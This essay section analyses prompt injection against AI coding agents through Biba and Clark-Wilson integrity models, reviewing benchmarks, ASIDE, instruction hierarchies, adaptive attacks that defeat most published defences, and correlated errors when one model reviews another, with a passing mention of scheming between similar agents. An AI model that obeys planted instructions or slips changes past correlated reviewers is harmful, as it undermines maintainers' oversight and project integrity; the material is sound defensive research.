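Biba's model distinguishes subjects from objects, and reading data from asking a program for a service. Conventional software fits this division fairly well. A payroll program's code determines what the program can do, and the salary file it reads affects only the amounts. A language model's behaviour depends on both its weights, which are numbers set by training, and all the text in its context window. A stranger's comment is an object while it sits on a project's website. Once an agent (the subject) fetches the comment, it helps determine what the agent does next, much as a line of code would.

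Biba did not discuss subjects like this, but his axioms show where the difficulty lies. Suppose the date library's agent runs at the high level under the ring policy. Reading the comment counts as observing, which the ring policy always allows. If the model treats a sentence in the comment as a request, however, the stranger has in effect invoked the agent, and axiom A3.5 forbids a low subject to invoke a high one. One axiom allows the event and another forbids it. The agent s can satisfy both only if every object o that it reads meets the condition

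il(s) ≤ il(o),

which is the reading rule of strict integrity. The low-water mark policy avoids the conflict in another way, because the agent falls to low as it reads, and a low stranger may invoke a low agent. Of Biba's three policies, only the ring policy needs the subject itself to keep observing and invoking apart, and write-protected coding agents work much like the ring policy.

Christodorescu and colleagues make a related comparison with dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches more code while it runs. Web pages do this constantly, but with controls. A site's owner can list where scripts may come from, and the browser limits the data each script can reach and can check that a script has not changed since the owner approved it. An agent has no dependable equivalent, because the source of an instruction in the context window is hard to establish and any barrier inside the model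 works only some of the time.

Databases once had a similar problem. A program would build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, and an attacker could type something that the database treated as part of the command. Narisetty and colleagues point out that programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before filling in the visitor's text, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. This works because database commands, unlike English, have a strict grammar that lets the software always separate the command from the data.

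The model's starting integrity level is also doubtful. Developers train models on large amounts of web text, and Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) note in *ASIDE* that this text does not mark which words are instructions and which are data. If a developer applied the low-water mark policy to training, the training program would fall to low integrity when it first read a stranger's web page, and the weights it wrote would be labeled low. Biba counts executing a program as observing it, so every agent running on those weights would start at low integrity and could never fix a bug in high-integrity code.

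Anyone who gives an agent a high integrity label is in practice endorsing its weights, usually based on the developer's testing. People also endorse open-source code from strangers, but a programmer can read that code first. Nobody can review billions of weights by reading them, so the endorsement depends on tests of how the model behaves.

### The separation score

An earlier paper from the same research group defined such a test. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, describe a model as a function g(s, d). Its first input, s, is the instruction the model should carry out, and its second, d, is the data it should work on. The function returns a probability for each possible output. The test adds a short command x, called a probe, to one input or the other and compares the results:

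sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))].

D measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ, and E averages over many examples. A model that joined its two inputs into one text would score zero, because it would behave the same wherever the probe was. A model that followed the probe only when it appeared among the instructions would score highly.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because the number of possible outputs is too large. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that is very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to decide whether a sentence about a product launch is positive, negative or neutral, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe.

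The practical separation score counts only the probes that the model answers when they are in its instructions. It is the share of these that the model does not answer when they are in the data. A second score, utility, is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in its instructions. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 probes in the instructions and 60 of those 80 in the data, its separation score is 20/80, or 25%, and its utility is 80%.

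The SEP dataset has 9,160 such examples. Zverev and colleagues wrote the 30 basic tasks and the 100 probes by hand and used GPT-4 to produce variations of the tasks. They tested nine models, with instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message. Separation ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%, so even the best model answered more than a quarter of the probes it should have treated as data.

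They then tried three remedies: telling the model explicitly which part of its input to obey, using software to search for a string of words that improved the score, and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. The table gives averages for the seven models whose weights were available.

| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Explicit explanation in the prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
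| Wording found by software | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning produced high separation but reduced utility considerably. Llama 2's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%, so it had learned to ignore probes almost everywhere, including where it should have answered them.

GPT-4 was the exception, as a better prompt raised its separation from 20.8% to 95.3% and its utility from 83.3% to 96.6%. It may have had an advantage because it helped write the dataset. The percentages also imply that it still answered about 400 probes placed in the data, although the prompt told it not to.

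A model can score well without being good at keeping instructions and data apart. GPT-3.5 scored higher than the more capable GPT-4 when neither had a special prompt, and smaller models in two other families also beat larger or newer ones from the same family. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to do two things at once and therefore leave the probe unanswered. The test may also have been unfair to some models, because it put the data in user messages, which developers train those models to obey. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The probes were harmless questions, not attempts to deceive, so the scores measure ordinary confusion and are of little use for predicting how the models would cope with an attacker.

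### ASIDE and labels inside the network

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues concluded that a real solution would probably require changing the design of the model. ASIDE is such a change. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. In a conventional model the word "delete" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's comment, and the model has to work out from the surrounding text which it is dealing with. ASIDE gives the word two embeddings. Instructions keep the usual one, and for data the program rotates it by 90 degrees, which means swapping the numbers in pairs and changing the sign of one in each pair:

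(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) ↦ (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …).

The surrounding software decides which text to rotate based on the text's source. An email program, for instance, would mark every email as data, and nothing the sender writes in the email can prevent the rotation. In Biba's terms, ASIDE attaches an integrity label to every token and carries that label into the network.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of which contained attacks. The models' separation on the SEP dataset was 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than that of conventional versions trained in the same way. The largest gain was in a Mistral model, but its utility on that dataset fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Utility changed much less in the other five models.

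They also measured how often planted instructions succeeded. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Where the planted instruction was | Conventional model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| In text such as emails and web pages | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| In material about computer code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| After the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| Before and after the data | 45% | 36% |

The averages don't show how widely the models differed. For Qwen3 8B, the third rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1%, while for Llama 2 7B it hardly changed and the fourth rate rose slightly.

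A further experiment helps to explain why the rates did not reach zero. Zverev and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell, from the network's internal state, whether a token belonged to an instruction or to data. With ASIDE, the classifier was right every time at the first layer and remained more accurate in later layers than it was with the other designs. When they gave the planted text the embeddings of instructions instead of data, the model obeyed it almost twice as often. The label was therefore present in the network and affected the result, yet the model still sometimes obeyed text labelled as data. A system that enforces Biba's axioms blocks any access that breaks them, whereas a model with ASIDE has learned to treat the label as one piece of information among others.

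The experiments covered only single exchanges with fixed attacks. In an agent's loop, the developer would also have to decide how to mark the model's own output. If the date library's agent summarised the bug report and the program marked the summary as an instruction, the stranger's remark would lose its label, as it does in unlabelled notes. Marking the summary as data would preserve the label, but the agent's own plans might then need different treatment. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with CaMeL or FIDES, which already track where text came from.

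### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI has tried to teach models to tell instructions from data without changing the models' design. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at the company proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), they trained the model to follow lower-ranking requests that were compatible with higher-ranking ones and to ignore those that conflicted. The ranks in OpenAI's *Model Spec* follow the same idea.

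These ranks partly resemble integrity levels that the model learns from examples and must enforce itself, but they concern authority, not trust in content. The hierarchy would not help with the stranger's comment that everyone skips the slow tests, because the comment gives no order for the maintainer's instruction to outrank.

This training at first gave weak protection against deliberate attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that existing attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model trained this way, succeeded 68% of the time on one benchmark and 75% on another.

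In *IH-Challenge*, a more recent paper from OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why it is difficult to train a model to rank instructions. When a model fails because it could not carry out an instruction, it is easy to mistake this for a failure to rank the instruction correctly. The model may also learn to refuse too much, since refusing everything is a simple way to avoid obeying the wrong person. Their training set has tasks whose answers a program can check, and during training another process keeps generating new attacks on the model.

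This raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1% and cut its rate of unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model also reached the top of an internal test of prompt injection against agents, which used a fixed set of attacks. The benchmark gain is large, but the remaining 5.9% average failure rate would be too high for an operating system enforcing file permissions.

A trained hierarchy also has few levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that earlier work ties authority to a few roles that the developer fixes during training. A colleague's design document and a stranger's comment would both reach the date library's agent as tool results and so have the same rank. Biba's labels could separate them, because he allowed any number of levels and compartments. The paper proposes stating each instruction's rank in the prompt, so that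 a developer could add levels without retraining the model. The model would still have to read the ranks correctly and follow them.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks tests a model only against texts written before the attacker saw the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and refined it over many rounds. The success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences.

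Some of the 12 were meant to stop users from extracting harmful information. The table gives results for defences against prompt injection.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the untrusted text as data, or repeats the user's request after it | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | StruQ | Every case tested |
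| Trains the model for agent tasks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two defences in the first row and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who got past every defence they faced. In a selected group of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants collectively succeeded in every case.

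Many of the texts the detectors missed did not look harmful or openly contradict the user. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many legitimate texts. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

Unlike a stranger posting one comment, these attackers could try again as often as they liked, had plenty of computing power, and, in the tests of detectors, could see the detector's score for each attempt. The rates in the table come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues make the narrower claim that a defence is not robust if it fails against any of these methods. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

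They are more hopeful about training against attacks that change as the model learns. In image recognition, only this kind of training on attacks produced meaningful robustness, and only against the types of attack it included. *IH-Challenge* trains models this way. An independent group of adaptive attackers would test its method better than the benchmarks Guo and colleagues used.

### Repeated attempts and rule C5

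Attackers can also try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, from tests in which an adaptive system planted instructions in material that a coding agent would read. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred.

It is worth comparing these figures with what chance alone would produce. If every attempt had the same independent probability p = 0.047 of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be

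1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The reported failure rate after a hundred attempts, 63%, is well below the prediction, most likely because some cases were much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts would then soon succeed in the easy cases and add little in the rest. Narisetty and colleagues describe the failure rate as climbing towards certainty, but their three figures don't quite show that. A 63% failure rate is still poor for a maintainer whose project lets anyone post a hundred comments.

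Newer models may do much better. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten of the difficult attacks in the SA-CUA experiments. However, a model that failed a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of resisting all ten.

More testing would narrow this range but would never satisfy Clark and Wilson's rule C5, under which a procedure that takes untrusted input must make a valid change or no change, whatever the input contains. Let p(d) be the probability that an untrusted text d leads the model to make an invalid change. C5 requires

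p(d) = 0 for every d.

A benchmark with n texts instead estimates the average

(p(d₁) + p(d₂) + … + p(dₙ)) / n.

If a model had no failures on a test the size of SEP, which has 9,160 texts, one could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.03%, but only for texts chosen in the same way as those in the test. An attacker chooses texts differently and needs only one for which p(d) is high. MetaSecAlign's failure rate, for example, rose from 2% to 96% under adaptive attack.

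Christodorescu and colleagues describe the problem in terms of the trusted computing base, the part of a system whose correct behaviour all its security depends on. In conventional systems this part is predictable. For example, a processor can mark a region of memory as data and will then never run anything in it as code. They ask readers to imagine building on a processor that respected the mark only most of the time. A check that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets 1% through, and an attacker can look for those. They think it may be impossible to prove a defence secure if it relies on such a component.

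The set-test-command program in the date library can meet C5, but a language model deciding which notes to promote would have only a measured failure rate. The maintainer might reasonably accept that rate for a hobby project, but it would not count as certification in Clark and Wilson's sense.

### Resistant models beside outside enforcement

Outside enforcement limits what the agent can do after an injection succeeds, but a low failure rate is still useful because fewer injections succeed. For example, CaMeL's quarantined model can misread a document and send the program down the wrong branch without breaking any policy. A model that ignored planted instructions would make that mistake less often. It would also propose fewer forbidden actions, so the user would see fewer approval requests and might read them more carefully.

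The two layers don't fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates would be a mistake. An attacker who knows about both can look for an action that the policy permits and the model will take.

Few people have tested outside enforcement against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Progent, a system that Shi and colleagues published in 2025. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Ordinary software does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can widen them during a task. Shi and colleagues had reported that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

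Narisetty and colleagues ran it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that also wrote the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and repeated everything three times. They designed their adaptive attack to make the rule-writing model treat a harmful action as a normal part of the task.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
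| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Adapting the attack did not make it more successful on average, unlike with the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. This may be partly because the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the planted text sound harmless to the rule-writer also made it less forceful to the agent. They wrote a single attack by hand, whereas Nasr and colleagues refined theirs over many rounds. They also did not try an attack that used only permitted actions. The defence required about 15 times as many model calls per task and greatly reduced the number of tasks completed.

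The workspace result came from the model's own behaviour. In a representative case, the agent read a planted instruction in a calendar entry but only answered the user's question about appointments. Narisetty and colleagues think the small model kept to the question because the task only involved reading. The banking and Slack tasks already required the agent to take actions, and planted actions succeeded more often there.

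Another approach assumes that the model cannot keep instructions and data apart, and checks what may have influenced each part of a tool call. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes one such system, CXI. Suppose a bug report leads the date library's agent to call the file-writing tool. The tool's name comes from a trusted list, so a check on where the characters came from would pass it. CXI treats the choice of tool as untrusted because the report prompted it. The report may supply the path of the faulty file if a validator accepts the path for that purpose, but it cannot choose the tool or mark the change as approved.

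In 400 test episodes with coding agents, CXI completed 231 tasks safely and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that the model is free of untrusted influence. CXI also does not measure the quality of the work, so a fix can pass every check and still be wrong.

### Judgment manipulation

A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still make bad decisions because of what it read. Qu and colleagues call this judgment manipulation. In one of their examples, a paper's boasts about its own importance sway an AI reviewer. In another, misleading product reviews cause a shopping agent to choose a poor product. Neither text contains an order, so the manipulation can work without the agent mistaking data for an instruction.

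Most of these tests cannot detect such a failure. SEP checks whether the model carries out a command in the data, and a boast contains no command. ASIDE would mark the boast as data, and the model would use it as data, as intended. Under the instruction hierarchy, there would be no conflict to resolve. A detector might catch some attempts if they came with an explicit instruction, so Qu and colleagues give detectors partial credit. They rate CaMeL as fully protecting the agent's choice of actions and the flow of data between tools, but not protecting the agent's judgment at all.

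A planner can avoid a stranger's instructions by choosing its tools without reading the stranger's text, but a reviewer has to read a paper to assess it. The untrusted text is the evidence for the reviewer's decision and has to influence it, so Qu and colleagues' condition concerns only irrelevant additions. They acknowledge the objection that the condition is too vague to be useful, and reply that naming the property at least exposes a gap in current defences. Their position paper reports no experiment, so it does not show how often such manipulation works.

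The condition is easiest to apply when the addition is plainly irrelevant, as with a boast. The stranger's comment on the date library is harder to classify. The stranger claims that the slow tests have been broken for months, and the wording doesn't show whether this is true. The maintainer would want the agent to take the claim into account if it is true, but it is misleading if the tests work. An agent that ignored every such remark would miss true reports of faults, which are the reason for reading bug reports. The agent could find out by running the slow tests, but only if it treated the remark as a claim to check before recording it as a fact.

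## Separation of duty when one model approves another's work

A second language model could review each change the date library's agent proposes to the instruction file, and it might check the stranger's claim if the agent doesn't. This resembles separation of duty, which Clark and Wilson require in their rules C3 and E4. They said it works unless the people involved conspire.

Separation of duty assumes that two parties would have to conspire to get a bad change through. This was reasonable for clerks, because two clerks who want to steal have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust each other to keep quiet. Two models can let the same bad change through without conspiring. If both have learned the same wrong rule about leap years, the second will approve the first one's mistake, and the damage is the same as if they had conspired. The reviewing model's errors therefore have to be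 largely independent of the proposer's, even if conspiracy has been ruled out.

One model may not be an independent check on another's work if both have the same blind spot or if the same hostile text reaches both. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also mention the possibility of scheming between similar agents, which they did not test.

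### The two-reviewer calculation

Suppose two reviewers read every proposed change, either can reject it, and each misses 10% of bad changes. Out of 1,000 bad changes, the first reviewer misses 100. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of bad changes pass both. If the second instead misses 60 of those 100, 6% pass both. The second reviewer can have the same overall miss rate of 10% in both cases.

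In general, if each reviewer misses a share p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that passes both is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With ρ = 0 this is p². With ρ = 1 it is p, so the second reviewer adds nothing. The 6% case corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.56. Similar reasoning applies when one model writes a change and another reviews it, except that the first error is the writer's.

### Similar mistakes in different models

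In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. Averaged across pairs of models, when both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%.

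Unlike the 60% in the invented example, this 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often the second model fails when the first does. It still matters for approval, because a reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer is unlikely to object to it.

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key for the others. The judges gave less accurate models too much credit, especially those from their own company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They also gave too little credit to models more accurate than themselves.

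Goel and Strüber's group measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so simple agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Their measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how much the two models agree and c_exp is how much they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

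In the main experiment, 39 models answered 8,707 hard questions in their own words, and nine judge models marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge. The judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, and after allowing for accuracy it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

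Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. The experiments do not establish that similarity causes the favouritism. The similarity scores also come only from multiple-choice questions, a more clear-cut task than reviewing a change to an instruction file.

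### Panels of newer models

Nine judges from seven model families took part in a test by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. They decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. "Wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people were divided, so some of these cases may be differences of interpretation.

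Newer models share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

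Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark, since three good judges would all disagree with a wrong answer key. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation for ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong in more than a third of cases, so a few mistakes in the key would affect their figures much less than those of the good judges.

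Using the same model twice is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made up of a single Qwen3 model. The table applies these correlations to the invented example, where each reviewer misses 10% of bad changes.

| Reviewers | Correlation | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Bad changes that pass both |
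|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Leading models from three companies | 0.56 | 60% | 6% |
| One Qwen3 model used twice | 0.94 to 0.97 | 95% to 97% | 9.5% to 9.7% |

The correlations come from different benchmarks and cover every kind of error, so the last column is only a rough guide to what would happen with instruction files.

### The same hostile text in both context windows

Benchmark correlations are also a poor guide to how two models will behave under attack. Suppose a stranger plants an instruction in a bug report. The agent reads the report, proposes a change to the instruction file and cites the report as its reason. The reviewing model opens the report to check the reason, which puts the planted text in its context window too. Choosing a reviewing model from another company may not help, because the attacker can look for wording that works on both models. Separate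 guard models have proved easy to fool in the same way.

Louck's memory system accepts an untrusted value if two independent parties confirm it, but it excludes this case. In Louck's example, two copies of the same web page do not count as two parties. The rule also applies to the stranger's remark about the slow tests, which contains no instruction, because two models that have both read the comment still rely on a single source.

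The maintainer could keep the bug report away from the reviewer, but the proposed change would still come from a model that had read the report. In Biba's terms, the proposal has low integrity and could carry the attacker's instruction to the reviewer in different words. A reviewer that sees only the proposal also cannot tell whether the slow tests are broken.

### Different evidence and different models

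The reviewer therefore needs evidence that did not come from the proposer or the stranger. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. For the date library, that evidence could come from a fresh run of the slow tests.

The proposer's reasoning may sway even a reviewer that has its own evidence. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, describes an earlier pilot in which later reviewers could see previous conclusions and only confirmed them. It is safer to start the reviewer in a new session, without the conversation that led to the change.

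Song's main experiment tested whether it helps to have a different model review the work. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written all 30 pieces, and a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 of the same ones, so together the two reviews found 85, or 57%. Two fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 between them, or 43%.

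GPT-5.4 missed 69% of the errors that the first review had missed, compared with 57% of all the errors. The two models therefore tended to miss the same errors, though less so than in the invented 6% case. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Software matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews against the original output.

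Using models that differ more can make their errors more independent, but one of them may be much less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open ones, which were wrong 34% of the time. If a leading model missed 10% of bad changes and a smaller model reviewing after it missed 34%, about 4.4% would pass both, compared with 6% for two leading models. But if the smaller model was equally unreliable on good changes, it would also reject about a third of those, and the maintainer would probably soon stop using it.

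### A fixed check or a person

A deterministic check such as set-test-command fails for different reasons than a model does. Its errors, such as accepting a bad command that is on the approved list, do not depend on what a model learned in training. The check cannot evaluate free-form prose, so someone has to review any other change to the instruction file.

That could be a person. The maintainer may know things that neither model has read, such as whether the slow tests passed yesterday. People also share errors, but fewer of them. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure that put Kohli's nine models at between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges on three datasets. The comparison favours people somewhat, because human majorities also determined which answers counted as correct. A maintainer who approves whatever the reviewing model has approved adds no independence, so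 it would help for the maintainer to read the change before seeing the model's verdict.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment protocol from the company ChainIT. Fixed rules check each payment that an agent proposes, and a person must approve any payment outside the agent's limits. The approval covers only that exact transaction, as in Louck's system. The same method could ensure that the program saves exactly the text the maintainer approved for an instruction file. The paper is a vendor's description of its own design and doesn't show how well the protocol works.

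### The case for model reviewers

A reviewer with correlated errors can still be useful. In the invented example, adding a second leading model cuts the share of bad changes that get through from 10% to 6%. A model can also read every change, while a person who reads only one change in ten will miss 90% of the mistakes, even if they catch every one in the changes they read. A maintainer who works alone may have no other reviewer available.

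Having one model review another's work costs little. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. A review added $0.12 to $0.25 per problem and took 30 to 75 seconds. The reviewer could not run the code, and it wrote the final version itself.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
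|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so a second look by the same model can help. The last row shows that review by a different model can make results worse. On these problems, the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether the reviewer and writer were different models.

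GPT-5.5 could break Claude's working programs because its version was final. Under separation of duty, a reviewer that rewrites a change becomes its author, and nobody has approved the new version. A reviewer that can only accept or reject changes may still reject a good one, but it cannot add a bad one of its own to the instruction file.

The maintainer can also measure how much two reviewers' errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. For the date library, these could be 100 deliberately bad changes to a copy of the instruction file. The number that both reviewers miss would be a more useful guide than either one's own miss rate, although an attacker would choose changes differently.
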